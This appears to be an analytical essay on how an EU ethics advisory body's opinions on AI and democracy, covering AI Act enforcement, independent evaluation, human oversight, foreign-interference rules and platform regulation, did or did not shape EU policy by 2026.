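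In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the two groups argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They call AI exceptional in how fast it develops and how it affects all aspects of life. AI systems are becoming more capable and can operate with less human direction, while governments, businesses, essential public services and crisis managers are coming to depend on them. Testing a product once and correcting mistakes later works badly if the product changes quickly and its users cannot do without it.

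The groups first ask the EU not to compromise its existing laws. They consider current legislation highly ambitious and want the EU to implement and enforce the AI Act despite "external pressures", while updating regulation as the technology advances. This request is compatible with their diagnosis that the old guard rails have failed if existing law is necessary but insufficient. Officials may still wonder why enforcing those guard rails comes first.

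Eight days after the request for enforcement, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act.

The groups would also let lower-risk applications move faster, but they want more thorough testing, closer human supervision and working safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to undo. Reversibility is a useful criterion alongside risk. If a letter-drafting tool works badly, a town hall can stop using it the same afternoon, but a system that has replaced the only staff who knew how to allocate hospital beds is much harder to remove, even if it makes few mistakes.

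But reversibility changes with use. A hospital may find a scheduling tool easy to remove in its first month but nearly impossible five years later, when it has built its other processes around the tool. A regulator who assessed the tool before launch would have passed it as low-risk. To catch such cases, regulators would have to reassess systems as dependence on them grew. This fits the groups' call for continuous monitoring but adds a good deal of work.

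The groups want both the development and the deployment of AI to follow a nuanced pace, but different speeds are also easier to apply to deployment. A company can train one general-purpose model that people later use both to draft letters and to control equipment, so nobody can neatly assign it to faster or slower development during training. The EU can set conditions for using such a model in Europe, but it has less influence over how quickly a company elsewhere builds the next one.

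### Independent evaluation and human oversight

According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's text, Europe should expand its capacity to evaluate and govern AI independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop it. This would require scientific and technical expertise, evaluation infrastructure, "technological sovereignty" and fewer strategic dependencies.

The EU already had some of the expertise. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, reported that the Commission announced the AI Act Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, on 1 June 2026. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, systemic risks and evaluation methods. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members first met in person on 23 November, a week after the joint statement. A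 panel that meets occasionally can judge whether a test is sound, but the call for evaluation infrastructure addresses a further need, for people to run the tests with enough computing power and access to the model.

The groups want evaluators to be independent of both developers and foreign powers, but these aims can conflict. A European institute that tests an American model may need the developer's cooperation to examine it properly. If Europe builds its own models to reduce its dependence, European evaluators may face pressure to be lenient with a domestic product that politicians want to succeed. Competing with foreign developers could also tempt governments to move faster on risky uses than the groups recommend. Independent evaluation would help even if Europe never built a leading model, so the EU could pursue it first.

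Incident reporting also depends on developers. The groups want the EU to learn from failures and near misses, but many of these will happen inside a company's own systems, where outsiders cannot see them. Uuk reported in November that the Commission was questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. On the day the joint statement appeared, the AI Office also briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Officials were therefore already following the subject, but a reporting system would give them information more regularly than questions sent after an incident becomes known.

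The groups also want to safeguard human agency through "meaningful human oversight". DG Humana, a Dallas nonprofit that takes no position on legislation, questions that phrase in an early response, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). It asks whether the agency in question belongs to the operator, the overseer or the person affected by the system. It imagines a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. The clerk may change any placement but has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each. The clerk cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants cannot challenge it.

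DG Humana based its comments on the abstract and the Commission's news page. The abstract lists fundamental rights and democratic accountability among the things to safeguard, so it covers the applicants to some extent. But as the example shows, an agency could appoint an overseer, record that the overseer approved every decision and still leave applicants with no protection. For oversight to be meaningful here, the clerk would need more time and an explanation of the ranking, and the applicants would need a way to appeal to someone with the power to change the result.

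## What reached EU policy

The Ethics Advice Mechanism says on its website that its advice "helps to shape policy and legislation across Europe". The 2023 opinion is a good test of that claim, because the Commission announced beforehand which policies it wanted the advice for, and officials have had more than three years to use it.

Three kinds of evidence could show that the group influenced EU policy: requests, citations and adoption. A request shows that the Commission wanted advice, or at least wanted to be seen asking for it. A citation in an official document shows that someone drafting policy had access to the group's text. Adoption, where a law or programme includes what the group proposed, matters most to the public. But it can be misleading, because other people may have proposed the same thing or the Commission may already have been planning it, so the dates need checking.

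The European Commission requested the advice and said it was intended for the revision of the European Democracy Action Plan and the new Defence of Democracy package. Evidence that the advice was cited or adopted is much harder to find.

### The Action Plan and the Defence of Democracy package

By the time von der Leyen wrote to the group, the Commission had already turned much of the 2020 Action Plan into draft laws. It proposed rules on political advertising in 2021, followed in 2022 by a directive against abusive lawsuits that aim to silence journalists and campaigners, and the European Media Freedom Act, which protects editorial independence. All three became law in 2024. They do much of what the group wanted for journalists, but the opinion cannot have prompted them.

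The Defence of Democracy package followed on 12 December 2023, less than six months after the opinion. According to the European Commission's *Defence of Democracy* (2023), the communication that introduced it, the package centred on a draft directive about lobbying for foreign governments. It also included two recommendations to member states, one on elections and one on citizen participation. An annex reviewed the Action Plan.

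Neither the communication nor its annex mentions the group or its opinion, although the communication has 130 footnotes citing opinion polls, court judgments and many of the Commission's own documents. Officials can use advice without crediting it, so the missing citation does not prove that nobody read the opinion. But the Commission had said in advance that the advice was meant for this package, and readers of the communication cannot tell whether it was used.

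Prainsack was more positive about the opinion's reception in her November 2023 interview with the European Science-Media Hub. She called von der Leyen and Šuica "extremely supportive" in bringing the opinion to places where it could make a difference, but did not name any measure that had changed because of it.

The same page announced that Prainsack would speak online at a European Parliament round table on AI and human values on 15 November. Parliament's research service was organising it with the office that runs Parliament's dialogue with religious and non-confessional organisations. The invitation suggests interest, but it came late to influence the AI Act, because Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in June and negotiators reached a deal less than a month after the round table.

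### Rules against foreign interference

Biller-Andorno and colleagues explain that international law offers limited help against foreign meddling in elections. Meddling typically counts as unlawful intervention only if it directly changes the result, attacks election infrastructure or uses false news to provoke violent unrest. Paying a platform to steer selected voters might violate a state's political independence, but lawyers disagree about when it does. These limits gave the EU a reason to write its own rules.

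To expose covert influence, governments may require more transparency from platforms, news producers and research bodies. The group worried that a government could abuse these requirements to stifle democratic life at home. It called this a form of "dual use", a term usually applied to technology with both civilian and military purposes.

In December the European Commission proposed national registers for organisations that try to influence policy or lawmaking on behalf of non-EU governments. The duty to register would cover lobbyists, think tanks, research institutes and civil society organisations alike, and the public could see the most important entries. The proposal also contained safeguards:

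- Independent authorities would supervise the system and could request only limited records, in justified cases.
- Organisations could challenge fines in court.
- They could ask the authority to withhold details that would endanger their staff.
- Member states could not add harsher duties, such as making an organisation declare foreign support in its publications.

The Commission contrasted this with Russia's "foreign agent" law, which lets the authorities intrusively inspect even organisations that are fully open about their foreign support, and threaten to dissolve them.

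If a foreign ministry paid a think tank in Vienna to campaign against an EU tariff, the think tank would have to register. The think tank would not have to register if the ministry only helped pay for its library. But if the ministry funded general research on trade, and a year later the think tank published a paper attacking the tariff, an authority would have to decide whether the money had paid for influence. A government that disliked the think tank could put pressure on it at that point. The safeguards reduce this danger, provided the authority and the courts really are independent.

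These safeguards address the group's concern fairly directly, but the Commission attributes them to case law of the EU's Court of Justice and to guidelines from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. The Court had ruled against Hungary's law on foreign-funded associations in June 2020. The group had also drawn on warnings from civil society organisations, which could raise them with the Commission directly. At most, the opinion added support for an argument that was already well established.

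The same applies to *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2836*, the part of the package on citizen participation. It encourages member states to involve citizens and civil society organisations in making policy, and to protect and support those organisations. The group had asked for similar support six months earlier. But the European Commission says the recommendation draws on the Conference on the Future of Europe, a large consultation of citizens in 2021 and 2022. The recommendation is not binding on member states.

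### Harmful but legal content

The group's main criticism of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 law on online platforms, is that its rules on removing content are too narrow. They cover only illegal content, although false news and conspiracy stories can be just as harmful and are often legal.

Besides its rules on removing content, the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections and public debate. A platform might, for example, stop fake accounts from pushing a post up the rankings, without anyone having to decide whether the post is true. Independent auditors check the companies' work.

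Biller-Andorno and colleagues knew that the largest platforms had extra duties. They objected that the law relies heavily on companies to regulate themselves, and doubted that companies would willingly comply in full where doing so would upset their business models. That doubt is reasonable, but the Commission can also enforce the duties. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks, after Romania's constitutional court had annulled the first round of a presidential election.

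A law that went further and required platforms to remove false but otherwise legal posts would raise a serious free-speech objection. Somebody would have to decide quickly whether each of an enormous number of posts was false. Companies that could be fined only for leaving false posts up would delete too much. The official view can also be wrong, particularly early in a crisis. And an authoritarian government like those the group described in 2024 could use such a law against its critics.

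The group does not specify what platforms should do with falsehoods that are legal. Assessing risks seems a better compromise than ordering removal, although a cautious company can also reduce its risks by quietly hiding lawful posts.

### Overlapping roles and private standards

The group also criticised the way EU laws assign duties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Data Governance Act, which deals with data sharing, and the AI Act each use their own set of roles. Imagine a hospital that shares patient records with a company so that the company can build a diagnostic tool:

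- Under the GDPR, the hospital is a "controller", and the company may be a "processor" or a second controller.
- Under the Data Governance Act, the hospital may also be a "data holder".
- Under the AI Act, the company is the "provider" of the tool, and the hospital becomes its "deployer" once it starts using it.

The laws protect people against different things, so having several roles becomes a problem only when the duties overlap or conflict and separate authorities enforce them. The group also saw a risk of duplicated safeguards in the draft European Health Data Space, a system for reusing health records. The draft would keep the data inside a secure system and still make anonymisation the main rule, even though anonymised records can be less useful for research. This criticism is unusual for the group, which asks for stronger protection almost everywhere else.

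The group wanted the draft AI Act to clearly define terms such as bias and the level of transparency required. Otherwise, private standards organisations would settle these matters without democratic debate. A standard might determine, for instance, how much more often a recruitment tool may wrongly reject women than men, which is a decision about fairness as well as a technical one.

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, still relies on such standards. If a high-risk system follows a harmonised European standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. One argument for this approach is that engineers know more than legislators about testing software. Companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the Commission can write its own specifications if the standards are missing or inadequate. But standards bodies will usually still fill in much of the detail.

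The standards then ran late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in case these took too long. The speed of the standards bodies would therefore partly determine when the rules began to protect people.

### Six proposals three years later

None of the following six proposals from the opinion had become EU policy in full by late 2026, though most had a partial counterpart.

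| The group's proposal | Closest EU measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A right to non-datafication | Patients may opt out of the reuse of their health records under the 2025 Health Data Space Regulation, with exceptions | A general right that also covers the collection of data |
| Publicly owned platforms | Commission websites where citizens comment on policy | A public alternative to commercial social media |
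| Sharing profits from data use | Those who reuse health data must publish their results | A public share of the profits |
| An early-warning channel for journalists and civil society | EU-funded alerts about attacks on the media | A simple way to report wider threats to democracy |
| Clearer legal roles | Defined roles within the AI Act, and a 2025 proposal to merge several data laws | One scheme that connects the roles across laws |
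| Human rights assessments before public-private partnerships | Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using many high-risk AI systems | Partnerships that do not involve such systems |

Rights assessments are probably the closest match between the opinion and EU policy, but the timing is evidence against the opinion's influence. Parliament included a similar duty in its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, six days before the date on the opinion.

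The EU was paying for something close to the group's proposed early-warning channel in other countries, while offering a narrower version at home. The European Commission had put €50 million into a system outside the EU that monitors conditions for civil society and gives early warning when they change. It also reported that one project it funds, Media Freedom Rapid Response, had documented 669 alerts involving 1,121 people or organisations in its second edition.

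The European Commission returned to the subject on 12 November 2025 with a new plan, the *European Democracy Shield*. Quaritsch (2025), in a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre, sorts its actions into three groups: coordination and information sharing, guidance and stronger existing laws, and funding and other support. CADE's *European Commission launches European Democracy Shield and Civil Society Strategy* lists a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, an independent network of fact-checkers and more support for local media among the plan's measures.

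The Centre would connect national authorities with media, civil society and researchers, and help member states detect threats such as foreign manipulation and cyber interference. This is useful, but it differs from the channel the group endorsed. A journalist under pressure from a national government needs a way to complain without going through that government's officials.

The plan's language is close to the group's idea of thick democracy. According to The Brussels Times' *European Democracy Shield*, the Commission presents democracy as a way of life and more than a system of governance. The group wrote in 2023 that democracy was more than a political regime. But the American philosopher John Dewey called democracy a way of life in the 1930s, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the Commission borrowed from the group's opinion.

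The EU has made little progress on public platforms. Its Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) describes two official websites: Have Your Say, where people comment on EU laws and policies, and the Citizens' Engagement Platform, where they work together on ideas. Both are public and neither depends on advertising, but people use them to address the Commission, so they do not replace the places where people argue about politics with one another.

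A week after presenting the Democracy Shield, the Commission proposed simplifying EU digital law. It wanted to merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, removing some of the overlap that the group had criticised. It also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the individual. That would move EU law further from a right to non-datafication. The Commission's stated aim was to cut costs for business and make Europe more competitive, so its motive differed from the group's even for the change the group might welcome. A year later, in its joint statement on AI, the group asked the EU not to compromise its existing laws.

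### How to recognise successful advice

Pykett et al. (2026), in *Ethics policy advisory ecosystems*, note that people sometimes argue that ethics committees change little on the ground, but call the claim "empirically untested". One way to investigate is to follow a single piece of advice, as Mohr, Busby and colleagues did in *Mapping the role of official bioethics advice in the governance of biotechnologies* with the European Group on Ethics' earlier opinion on commercial cord blood banking.

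The speakers at the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November 2026 webinar saw success differently, agreeing that identifying and clarifying the ethical question is often the most important step. Margit Sutrop, a philosopher and member of the Estonian parliament, said the purpose was to help decision-makers recognise the values and assumptions in their decisions and reflect on them critically.

By that standard, the 2023 opinion could have succeeded even if the Commission adopted none of its proposals. An official who read it might have strengthened a safeguard in the foreign-interference directive or argued against a harsher option, but the published text would not show whether the opinion had influenced it. Interviews with the drafters, or a comparison of drafts from before and after June 2023, could help to show this. Requiring the Commission to answer each recommendation in writing would be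 simpler still.
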